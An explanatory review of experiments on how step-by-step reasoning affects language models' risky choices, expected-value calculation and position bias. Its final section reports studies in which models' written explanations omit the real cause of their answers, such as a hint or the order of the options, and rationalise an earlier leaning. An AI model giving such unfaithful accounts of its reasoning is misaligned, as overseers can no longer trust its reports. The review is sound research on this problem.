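Finally, they asked GPT-4 to play a teenager, a middle-aged person or a senior citizen, or to advise one. It became less loss-averse as a teenager and slightly less loss-averse as a senior citizen, but its risk aversion didn't change in either role. As an adviser, it suggested that senior citizens be less loss-averse than the other two groups. Specifying who was choosing therefore changed GPT-4's answers more than asking it to reason did, although the prompt also told it to act on that person's preferences.

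### What was left for reasoning to improve

The prompt for the loss gamble stated the expected value. Tversky and Kahneman's computer also displayed it, so including it makes the comparison with people fairer, but it makes the test of step-by-step prompting much weaker. In 2022, step-by-step prompting had helped most with multiplying and adding, which the experimenters had already done here. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning improves the calculation. The higher scores in the STEER benchmark, where models had to work out expected values themselves, don't contradict its result.

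GPT-4 also had little room to become more consistent, because it had qualified for the experiment by being consistent. Its treatment of probabilities for gains was already undistorted. The main thing left to change was its attitude to risk, particularly for losses.

The null result is some evidence on that point, provided that GPT-4 reasoned before choosing. To maximise expected payoff, it only had to accept every sure loss below $95 and reject the rest. The prompt gave that number, so no calculation was needed. If reasoning did not bring GPT-4's choices closer to this rule, then asking the model to reason in steps does not by itself make it risk-neutral, even when the prompt supplies the number it needs.

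Testing GPT-4 Turbo would have been more revealing, because it distorted the probabilities of losses and did not always follow its own stated strategy. Reasoning before choosing might reduce either fault, but Ross and colleagues report no step-by-step results for this model.

### A gamble that cannot separate the choosers

The sure amounts are a further difficulty. For a risk-neutral chooser, the certainty equivalent of the printed gamble (a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100) is its expected value, −$95. For a chooser with the 1992 parameters, the larger loss gets the weight

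w(0.9) = 0.9^0.69 / (0.9^0.69 + 0.1^0.69)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.775,

and the smaller loss gets the remaining 0.225. The equally bad sure loss c then satisfies

c^0.88 = 0.775 × 100^0.88 + 0.225 × 50^0.88 ≈ 51.6,

which gives c ≈ $88 (λ cancels out). The students' actual median for this gamble was −$85.

The seven sure losses on the list were $50, $52.60, $56.41, $62.01, $70.23, $82.29 and $100. The risk-neutral chooser, as before, accepts the first six and rejects the last. The human-like chooser does the same, whether its certainty equivalent is −$85 or −$88, so the experimenter records about −$91 for both choosers.

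The shape of the value function doesn't affect the answers here either. If a chooser treats the probabilities as stated, the certainty equivalent falls between −$93.30 and −$100 for every positive value of the exponent β, so strongly risk-seeking and strongly risk-averse choosers give the same seven answers. A chooser who values money linearly would change an answer only by distorting the probabilities severely, treating the 90% chance as less than about 65%.

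The difficulty comes from the spacing. Neighbouring amounts are $2.60 apart at the small end of the list and $17.71 apart at the large end, so the list is least precise where a large loss is likely. Tversky and Kahneman had two more gambles with the same pair of losses. With the same seven amounts, the results would be:

| Chance of losing $100 (otherwise $50) | Risk-neutral certainty equivalent | Students' median | Largest sure loss that each accepts |
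|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$55 | −$59 | $52.60 (risk-neutral), $56.41 (students) |
| 50% | −$75 | −$71 | $70.23 for both |
| 90% | −$95 | −$85 | $82.29 for both |

A second, finer list, like the one given to the students in 1992, would have solved most of this problem. Seven amounts spaced evenly from $82.29 to $100 would be about $3 apart, which is close enough to distinguish −$88 from −$95. Ross and colleagues describe only one list per gamble.

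The problem probably extends well beyond one gamble. The printed amounts fit a spacing rule that works for any pair of outcomes. If the experimenters applied it to all 28 of the 1992 loss gambles, a risk-neutral chooser and one with the students' median certainty equivalents would give identical answers on 17 gambles and differ in one answer on each of the other 11, for a total of 11 differences in 196 answers about losses. Mild caution would be just as hard to detect. The chooser with an exponent of 1.1, who finds a 50% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $53, would answer that list exactly as a risk-neutral chooser does, because the nearest amounts are about $40 and $65.

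Repeated sampling partly makes up for this. If a model's switching point varies between replies, the average can fall between two listed amounts and give a finer reading. Repetition helps less when the model gives the same answers every time. Large shifts in risk attitude would also have shown up somewhere among the 56 gambles, as they did with the single example. The null result is therefore evidence against a large effect of the prompt on GPT-4's attitude to losses, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

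### Whether the reasoning came first

All of this assumes the prompt made GPT-4 reason before choosing. The published baseline format puts the seven decisions first, followed by a line for the reason. It also includes the instruction to "not add any additional words" outside the format. The baseline choices were therefore direct answers. Neither removing the line for the reason nor shuffling the seven amounts significantly changed them.

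The paper's appendix includes the baseline, role-play and advice prompts but not the chain-of-thought prompt. If Ross and colleagues added a request for step-by-step reasoning and kept the rest of the prompt, the request conflicted with the required answer format. If GPT-4 followed the format, it would have written its reasoning in the last line, after all seven choices, or left it out. The experiment would then have compared two sets of answers given without prior reasoning, so finding no substantial change would be unsurprising.

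Ross and colleagues may well have changed the format. They cite Kojima and colleagues for the technique, and in that work the reasoning came before the answer. In their own game about dividing money, they also had the player who received an offer write a calculation line before accepting or rejecting it. The obvious place to look for the missing wording is the folder of gambling prompts in the code they released.

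Even when GPT-4 reasoned before answering, each reply covered seven choices at once, so it could have chosen a switching point in one short passage and filled in the list from it. If each sure amount had been in a separate prompt, the model would have had to reason seven times, with more chances both to apply a rule and to abandon it.

### One curve from one model

The size of the effect is hard to judge because Ross and colleagues show it only as a plotted curve. They give no fitted parameters for GPT-4 with and without the prompt, no test of the difference between them, and no threshold for a "substantial" change. Ten replies to each of 56 gambles make 560 lists, enough for a reasonable average across all the gambles, but ten replies give an imprecise choice rate for any one gamble.

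The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Later systems differ from it in ways that matter to this question, most importantly that many now reason at length without being asked. GPT-4's baseline choices followed much the same strategy when the temperature was set to 0, and ten replies to the same list showed no variation.

Ross and colleagues are cautious about how far their findings reach. They warn that models may have memorised the experiments, that hypothetical choices can differ from real ones, that models can be sensitive to constraints on reply format, and that many other wordings remain untried. A model that passes the competence test may still misunderstand the game. They also decline to generalise about language models as a class, since a model can be competent in one game and not in another. Claude 2.1, for instance, passed the test for dividing money but failed the one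 for gambles.

The paper also questions whether risk neutrality is always the right goal, since some users have financial goals, such as retirement, that call for more risk aversion. A prompt that moved GPT-4 towards maximising expected payoff could make it a worse adviser for someone about to live on their savings.

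## Calculating and comparing expected values

The prompt in the GPT-4 experiment gave each gamble's expected value, so there was no arithmetic for reasoning to improve. When a model has to calculate the expected values itself, it usually identifies the larger one far more often if it reasons first. Most of this gain comes from better arithmetic. Reasoning helps much less when the model must also judge how likely something is, or when it must predict the choices of people, who often reject the option with the higher expected value.

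### Writing out the sum

One example question in STEER, Raman and colleagues' benchmark of economic rationality, compares two jobs. Job P pays $75,972 a year with no bonus. Job Q pays $69,183 a year, with a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. The task is to pick the job with the higher expected salary, so attitude to risk doesn't matter and there is one right answer.

A model that gives a direct answer has to produce "P" or "Q" without writing down any intermediate result. A model that reasons first can split the multiplication into easy parts:

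- 50% of $15,882 is $7,941.
- 5% of $15,882 is $794.10.
- 0.34% of $15,882 is about $54.
- The bonus is therefore worth $8,789.10 on average.
- Job Q has an expected salary of $69,183 + $8,789.10 = $77,972.10.

After that, the model only has to see that $77,972 is more than $75,972.

A direct answer can still be right, because a rough estimate is often good enough. Half of $16,000 is $8,000, which puts job Q at about $77,200, well above job P. But if job P paid $77,500, the rough estimate would favour P even though Q is worth more. Written arithmetic should therefore help most when the two expected values are close or the numbers are awkward, and least when one option is obviously better.

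### Where step-by-step prompting helps

Results from other tasks also suggest that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with calculation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (those that a program could solve by following rules), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without it.

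Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions that had an equals sign in them or in the model's reply.

They also separated planning, which turns a problem into equations, from execution, which solves them. Reasoning helped mainly with execution, but passing the model's equations to a solver program worked even better. In the job question, the plan is to compare 69,183 + 0.5534 × 15,882 with 75,972, and a calculator can do the arithmetic. A step-by-step prompt therefore helps a model less if it can use a calculator.

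More recent results support this. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting. They also found that models told to give only the answer were more likely to write a long reply when the question was hard. On both of their mathematics benchmarks, each 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long reply by about 11%. If models do the same with gambles, their supposedly direct answers will contain the most reasoning where the arithmetic is hardest, and comparing prompts will understate the effect of reasoning on those gambles.

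These results give good reason to expect fewer wrong totals when a model reasons about gambles, but they provide little evidence about whether it will become more or less cautious.

### The certainty and reflection effects

Raman and colleagues tested 14 models on STEER, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4 Turbo, and asked for explanations in two ways. In the "together" version, the model explained its reasoning and chose an option in the same reply. In the "separate" version, they first gave the model the question and options and asked only for its reasoning. In a second call, they gave it the options without the question and asked it to choose.

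These requests resemble zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, but they were for an explanation rather than step-by-step thinking. The second call also left out the question, whereas Kojima and colleagues repeated it. The "together" request does not specify whether the explanation comes before the choice.

Every model improved overall when it explained its reasoning. The largest gains were on the easier questions and on those about human biases under risk. GPT-4 Turbo's most striking results were on questions about two of these biases.

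The certainty effect is the extra attraction that people feel to a sure thing. An example in STEER offers two choices:

- $30 for certain, or an 80% chance of $45
- a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45

Many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. This pattern, called the certainty effect, violates the independence axiom, because the second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. The expected values are $30 and $36 in the first choice and $7.50 and $9 in the second, so someone who picks the option with the higher expected value will choose the $45 gamble both times. GPT-4 Turbo's normalised score for avoiding the certainty effect rose from 0.079 to 0.508 when it explained its reasoning.

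The gain could well come from better calculation, but comparing expected values isn't the only consistent policy. Someone who values money by its square root takes the chance of $30 both times, because the square root of 30 (about 5.48) is slightly more than 80% of the square root of 45 (about 5.37). Unless a question fixes one of the two choices, STEER's answer key can match only one of these policies.

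The reflection effect is a reversal in people's attitude to risk when gains become losses. In STEER's example, people tend to choose a sure gain of $50 over a 50% chance of gaining $100, but a 50% chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $50. GPT-4 Turbo's score for avoiding this pattern rose from 0.390 to 0.865.

Better arithmetic doesn't explain that improvement well, at least on questions like the example. The two options have the same expected value in both choices, so a model that calculates correctly finds a tie and must choose on some other basis. It may have detected that the choices mirror each other, or matched the question to a famous problem and reproduced the textbook warning about it. As with other pairs of choices that differ only in sign, the human pattern doesn't necessarily break the axioms.

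A separate result fits the arithmetic explanation better. On STEER's questions about maximising expected utility, GPT-4 Turbo did worst when the options were medical treatments. Raman and colleagues found these answers noisier, but not consistently biased towards or away from risk. Arithmetic mistakes should produce errors in both directions, rather than mostly in one as caution would. Raman and colleagues instead suggest that the model did worse because safety training may have taught it to treat medicine as a sensitive subject.

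These scores are best not converted to percentages, because the published formula doesn't always match the description of the score. The formula subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from the model's accuracy, then divides the result by the accuracy of random guessing. But Raman and colleagues describe the normalised score as falling between −1 and 1, and interpret it as the share of the gap between guessing and perfection that a model has closed. The two versions agree when a question has two options. With four options, a model that gets 70% right would score 1.8 by the formula and 0.6 by the description. The direction of GPT-4 Turbo's gains is clear either way.

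### Predicting people's choices

The clearest evidence that reasoning improves the comparison of expected values comes from a study of how well models predict people's choices. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large dataset of choices between gambles that includes the proportion of people who chose each option.

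The prompt described a person choosing between two gambling machines "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". It listed the possible rewards and their probabilities, but not the expected values, and asked which machine the person chose. One version instructed the model to reply with A or B and give no explanation. The other ended "Let's think step by step before answering with A or B", which is almost the 2022 wording.

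The first two columns of results show the correlation between the models' predictions and the choice with the higher expected value. The rest compare the predictions with what people chose.

| Model | Expected value: direct | Expected value: step by step | People: direct | People: step by step | Squared error, people: direct | Squared error, people: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
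| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

GPT-4o, which gave one answer to each problem, chose the machine with the lower expected value on about 36% of the problems when it answered directly and about 3% when it reasoned first. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. All four models had a lower correlation than people when they answered directly and a higher one when they reasoned first.

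To find out what was wrong with GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 models of human choice to them. In the best fit, a mixture, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to treat probabilities as stated most of the time, but to ignore them in a minority of cases and weight every outcome equally. A chooser who ignores probabilities in this way would value a 10% chance of $100 at $50, and would take it over a sure $20. This mistake is hard to make after writing out "10% × $100 = $10".

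The reasoned answers were much less impressive as predictions of human behaviour. Their correlation with people's choices rose slightly in all four models, but their squared error got worse in three. This increase in error was partly because reasoning made the answers nearly identical from one sample to the next, so Liu and colleagues collected only one per problem. If 60% of people choose machine A, an estimate of 50% has a squared error of 0.01, while a single answer of "A" counts as 100% and has an error of 0.16. GPT-4o, the exception, had also given only one direct answer per problem, so using a single reasoned answer did not put it at a disadvantage.

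Expected utility fitted GPT-4 Turbo's direct answers better than expected value did, with squared errors of 0.114 and 0.161 respectively. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the answers correctly reflected that people don't value money in proportion to its amount. When the model reasoned first, its predictions moved close to expected value, so reasoning seems to have removed this pattern along with the arithmetical errors.

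The models compared expected values partly because the prompt said that the person wanted to maximise dollars, which, taken literally, calls for that comparison. When the prompt said that the chooser was a monkey, GPT-4o's chain-of-thought predictions became less rational and closer to human choices. Their correlation with real people's choices was 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompt described a man or woman of a given age.

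In a further test, the models made the choices themselves. The correlation between GPT-4o's choices and expected value rose from 0.29 to 0.93 when it reasoned, but this prompt, too, had told it to maximise dollars. The result shows that reasoning helps a model carry out that goal, but not that a model would adopt the goal without being told, so it is compatible with the null result for GPT-4.

Some newer models make few mistakes of this kind on simple gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often seven models chose a gamble over a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99% of trials when it had the higher expected value and in 3% when it had the lower one. For the older GPT-4o mini, the figures were 83% and 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down about one in six of the better gambles but accepted only about one in nine of the worse ones, which looks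 more like caution than poor arithmetic. Because these figures compare models rather than prompts, they can't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning. When the expected values were equal, GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 28% of trials, a preference for the sure amount that expected value can't explain.

### When the model must supply the probability

Decisions outside the laboratory seldom come with stated probabilities. A university adviser deciding whether to offer a struggling student extra support has to estimate the risk that the student will drop out, then weigh it against the costs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on decisions like this one and measured the two steps separately.

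Suppose unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. If the probability of dropping out is p, offering support has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 100, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × 1,000. Support is the better choice when

p ≥ 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.091.

The model's output included both a probability and a decision, so Yamin and colleagues could check whether the two were consistent. If the model estimates the risk at 30%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 300, compared with 70 for offering support. Doing nothing is therefore inconsistent with that estimate, whether or not the estimate is good.

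When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities, and the larger models were barely better than the smaller ones. A step-by-step prompt that told the models to work out the expected value of each choice and pick the better one reduced the error rate to 5–8% for three of the larger models, but the rate was still 15–50% for the smaller ones. Unlike "Let's think step by step", this prompt supplied the decision rule. This is good evidence that writing out a known rule helps a capable enough model apply it.

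Reasoning did much less to keep the probabilities steady. Yamin and colleagues had first asked for each probability in a separate conversation that mentioned no costs. The models' estimates shifted once costs were mentioned, although the evidence about the student was the same. After allowing for random variation between replies, the shift was 0.16–0.24 for direct answers and 0.10–0.27 with reasoning. Even with perfect arithmetic, a model might put the risk at 6% when asked about it alone, which calls for no support, and at 20% once it has read that a dropout costs 1,000.

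Models face a similar problem when the uncertain event is whether they themselves are right. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice exams in which a refusal scored zero. In the riskiest of the main tests, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays on average only when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 8 > 0, so p must exceed 8/9, or about 89%.

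To test the calculation on its own, Wu and colleagues removed the exam question and left a pure gamble on four options. At an extreme setting, a right choice earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could not gain by playing. The models refused the pure gamble 93–99% of the time. With the same payoffs attached to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they refused only 6–42% of the time. The exam prompt had asked them to reason before answering, so a lack of written reasoning doesn't explain their failure to refuse.

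Wu and colleagues concluded that the models could reason about expected value but often failed to combine it with answering a question and estimating their own confidence. They tried two remedies. One was a single prompt that took the model through all three steps in one reply. The other split the steps into separate calls, so that the model answered the question, then estimated the chance that its answer was right, then decided whether to submit it. The average scores with a penalty of 8 points were:

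| Prompt | MedQA (medicine) | MMLU (mixed subjects) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Payoffs stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one reply | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

A perfect score is 1. Listing the steps in one prompt made almost no difference, but splitting them into separate calls helped a great deal. Even so, the average model would have done better on MedQA and GPQA by refusing every question, which scores zero.

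Separate calls seem to work partly because they lead the model to calculate expected values. Wu and colleagues found these calculations written out far more often in replies from separate calls than in the others. In one sample reply, a model that was 95% confident calculated 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and decided to answer. In another, with the same confidence and payoffs, the model reasoned that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain, without calculating the expected value.

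The remedy slightly lowered scores when the penalty for wrong answers was small. With 4 points for a correct answer and a 1-point penalty for a wrong one, even a random guess among four options earns 0.25 points on average, so a model should always answer. The models still refused some questions, and their average GPQA score fell from 0.35 when the prompt did not mention the payoffs to 0.30 with separate calls.

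Earlier reasoning could also interfere with a later step. Wu and colleagues asked a model how confident it was in its answer, showing it either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. On MMLU, including the reasoning made the stated confidence a worse guide to how often the model was right. The option with the better confidence estimates also led to higher final scores in 10 of 12 comparisons.

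Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the same weakness. On GPQA with the 8-point penalty, they scored −1.74 and −1.41 when the prompt stated the payoffs, and −0.52 and −0.23 with separate calls.

A model may also have to decide what to find out before it chooses. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) separates the accuracy a model loses by gathering unhelpful information from the accuracy it loses by drawing the wrong final conclusion. Across eight reasoning models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor information-gathering by only 3.0.

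## Risk aversion, randomness and the order of options

Reasoning can change a model's choices in ways other than improving its arithmetic. Suppose a model takes the riskier of two options in 55% of trials when it answers directly and in 90% when it reasons first. Reasoning may have made the model less averse to risk, or the model may have slightly preferred the riskier option all along and acted on that preference more reliably after reasoning. If the experimenter always listed the riskier option first, reasoning may instead have strengthened the model's position bias, which is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list.

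In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster measure risk aversion, randomness and position bias separately. When they asked four small open models to reason before choosing, the models' choices became more deterministic, though barely in one case. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. Position bias increased in all four, even relative to the strength of their preferences.

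### Scores as utilities

Before writing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If the only possible answers are the labels A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) / (exp(u_A/τ) + exp(u_B/τ)),

where u_A and u_B are the scores and τ is the temperature. Economists have used this formula since the 1970s to describe people's choices. In their random utility model, a chooser adds a random amount to the utility of each option and takes the option with the highest total, so the better option usually wins but not always. Buchanan and Foster prove that a language model's rule for picking a token is equivalent to this one. The scores act as utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the random amounts.

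Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. The equivalence doesn't show that the model has stable preferences, because it holds for any scores. Experiments are needed to find out whether the scores behave like preferences.

Each prompt offered two portfolios for the coming year, described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary). Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model's next token was its choice. As in the GPT-4 experiment, the prompt gave the expected values, so there was no arithmetic to correct.

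Buchanan and Foster assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, with R = μ² + σ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. This is the expected utility of a chooser whose utility for a return x is x − βx². A risk-neutral chooser has a β of 0, and a higher β means more risk aversion.

A safer portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has an R of 125, while a riskier one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% has an R of 1,044. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 7 percentage points higher and its R is 919 higher, so a chooser prefers it only if β is below 7/919, or about 0.0076.

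The difference between the two scores is then

u_A − u_B = α + κ(V_A − V_B).

The scale term, κ, determines how strongly a difference in utility affects the choice. Without position bias and at a temperature of 1, the model chooses an option with 3 more units of utility 53% of the time if κ is 0.04 and 86% of the time if κ is 0.6. The position term, α, measures the bias toward option A, which always comes first.

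Buchanan and Foster separated α from preference by presenting every pair twice, swapping the order of the portfolios the second time. Suppose the first option's score exceeds the second's by 3 in one order and by 1 in the other. Half the sum, 2, is the advantage of coming first, and half the difference, 1, is the preference between the portfolios. This model chooses the first option in both orders, even though it prefers one of the portfolios.

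The swap can't show whether a model favours the first position or the letter A. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position is what matters. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for much longer lists, where models favoured early options even when the numbering ran backwards.

### What reasoning did to the three terms

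In an appendix, Buchanan and Foster report results for four models that explained their reasoning before making a final choice. Each cell in the table below gives the estimate for direct answers, then the estimate with reasoning. The last column is the position term divided by the scale term.

| Model | Scale κ | Risk aversion β | Position α | α/κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.17 → 2.63 | 4.5 → 14.4 |
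| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.38 → 1.52 | 3.9 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.72 → 2.13 | 2.9 → 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.30 → −1.14 | 1.0 → −1.9 |

The increase in scale looks real in every model except Gemma 2. Buchanan and Foster also tried two other prompt wordings that did not ask for reasoning. In the other three models, neither wording brought the scale close to its value with reasoning.

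The falls in risk aversion are less convincing, because a request to reason also changes the prompt's wording, and some other rewordings changed β by more. Rewording the prompt lowered Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama's to 0.0058 with one wording and 0.0002 with the other.

Position bias grew in Llama, Ministral and Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 it reversed and became larger, so the model favoured the second option. The reversal deserves less weight than the other results because Qwen 3's position term was already −0.97 without reasoning on a different sample of portfolio pairs, while the other three models' terms hardly changed between samples.

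With reasoning, Llama's position term rose from 0.17 to 2.63, more than the increase in scale alone would explain. The scale grew by a factor of 4.7. Multiplying all of Llama's scores by that factor would have raised the position term only to about 0.81, without changing how position weighed against preference.

Dividing α by κ removes this side effect and expresses the bias in percentage points of expected return, with R held fixed. For Llama, listing an option first had the same effect as raising its expected return by 4.5 points when the model answered directly and by 14.4 points when it reasoned. Returns in the experiment spanned only 16 points. The ratio roughly tripled for Llama and Gemma 2, nearly doubled in size for Qwen 3 and rose by about 60% for Ministral.

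### More decisive, but not more rational

The fitted terms for Llama show what this can do to a single choice. For the safer portfolio (5% return, 10% standard deviation) and the riskier one (12% and 30%), they imply these chances of choosing the safer one:

| | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Safer portfolio first | 56% | 90% |
| Safer portfolio second | 47% | 4% |
| Average of both orders | 51% | 47% |

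Without reasoning, Llama chooses almost at random. With reasoning, it almost always chooses the same portfolio when the options are in a given order, but which portfolio it chooses depends on that order. Someone who repeated the question many times in only one order would see what looks like a stable preference.

If the safer portfolio were always listed first, reasoning would appear to make Llama much more cautious, since its share of safe choices rises from 56% to 90% in that order. But its estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, enough to shift its underlying preference from the safer portfolio to the riskier one.

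Swapping the order of two portfolios does not change their returns or risks, so no utility function over portfolios can explain why a model would firmly prefer the safer one in one order and the riskier one in the other. Lowering the temperature would similarly make any model with such a bias choose more firmly in each order, because it reduces randomness without changing which option scores higher. Less randomness makes choices more rational only if they then reflect a preference between the options themselves.

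These percentages are illustrative, because the terms are averages over many pairs, and the appendix gives no standard errors for the estimates with reasoning. It also doesn't explain how Buchanan and Foster read the scores after the models had written their reasoning. If they read them at the end of a single written chain, the model may already have stated its choice, and the scores would then mostly repeat it. Another run might end in a different choice, so a larger scale would overstate how consistent the model is across runs.

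*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) warns against inferring a risk attitude from a fitted utility function before checking that the function predicts the model's behaviour. After Buchanan and Foster removed position bias, their equation explained 89–91% of the variation in the score gaps for these four models' direct answers. They give no corresponding figure for the reasoned answers.

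*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* also fits separate terms for decisiveness and bias, in a game with a correct answer. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player samples them before naming the odd one out. Extended reasoning made the final choices depend more strongly on the evidence, but it only partly reduced preferences for particular buttons that were unrelated to the evidence. These preferences varied widely, even among the models that played well. Bias tended to shrink with extended reasoning in these models, which had adjustable reasoning effort, so its growth in Buchanan and Foster's four models may not be typical.

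### When the order decides

Buchanan and Foster's main results come from twelve models that answered directly with a single token. Their choices were coherent by most measures. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it. The models' preferences were also transitive in 86–100% of the tests, depending on the model.

Position mattered most when the options were close in value. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the higher score went to the same place in both orders, which means that position rather than content settled the choice:

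| Type of pair | Choices settled by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% |
| Higher return in exchange for higher risk | 14% |
| Nearly equal in utility | 42% |

According to the main text, models show the bias only when the portfolios are identical, in which case it does no harm. But the order of the options also determined about 14% of the choices between more return and less risk, which are the choices that reveal an attitude to risk.

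Position should determine more choices when the ratio of α to κ is larger. If the bias were constant, a model would choose whichever option was in the same position in both orders whenever the difference in utility was smaller than that ratio. Llama's threshold would then rise from 4.5 points to 14.4 with reasoning. Buchanan and Foster did not repeat the count with reasoning, so the increase remains a prediction.

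The models also did badly on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an obviously worse third portfolio should not change the odds between the original two. This condition differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. A perfect score is 1, and a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, and those with the most severe position bias tended to do worst.

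Whether reasoning reduces position bias seems to depend on the kind of question and on how the model learned to reason. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models are less sensitive than others to where the relevant text appears among several documents. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models and likewise found that the order of gambles had little effect on reasoning models. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models acting as judges favoured the last option, and that position affected them much less on factual questions than on questions of human preference. A choice between return and risk is more like a question of preference, since it has no factually correct answer.

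Training can also change a model's position bias. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B further to follow a nearly risk-neutral utility function, and part of that training taught it to treat identical portfolios equally. Its position term fell from 0.17 to −0.004, and its risk aversion on new pairs was close to the target.

### Whether the reasoning causes the choice

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the position bias or introduce new "path dependence". If the reasoning rationalises the bias, the model already leans towards the first option and writes a justification for it. Under path dependence, the order of the options affects the reasoning, which then leads to the choice. A model that begins by listing the merits of option A, for example, may never give option B the same attention. The appendix doesn't test either explanation, but experiments on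 other tasks are relevant to both.

The best-known early evidence for rationalisation involved the order of options. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the models' worked examples so that the correct answer always came first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and their explanations supported it without mentioning the pattern. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites this work as evidence that explanations can rationalise answers driven by unmentioned cues.

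Newer models seem much less susceptible to that trick. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 with 100 medical exam questions. The correct answer in the three worked examples was always B. When the correct answer to the new question was not B, the models chose B only 1–2% of the time.

A plain hint was far more effective. When told in the prompt that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74–85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude did so about half the time. Although position no longer strongly affected the answers to these questions, the models could still give explanations that left out the cause of their answers.

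Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the initial leaning directly by recording the probabilities that three small open models gave to each answer without reasoning. They then compared these probabilities with the reasoning and the final answer. Their closest analysis was of Mirstral 7B on questions of everyday knowledge. When the model initially leaned strongly towards an answer, it usually kept that answer, and its reasoning was shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options. When the leaning was weak, the final answer depended more on the reasoning.

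A model can strongly favour one of two equal options because of its position, so reasoning does not necessarily have the most influence when two portfolios are close in value. When Buchanan and Foster offered Qwen 3 8B two identical portfolios, one label received about 99% of the probability on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the split was only about 58 to 42. Rationalisation is therefore a plausible explanation for Qwen 3, but less so for Llama, where the initial leaning was weak and the bias grew the most.

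A model may also favor an option before it writes anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call a software tool. A simple classifier could usually predict the decision from the model's internal activations before any reasoning appeared. This alone doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect, since an obvious request may have a predictable answer however the model reaches it.

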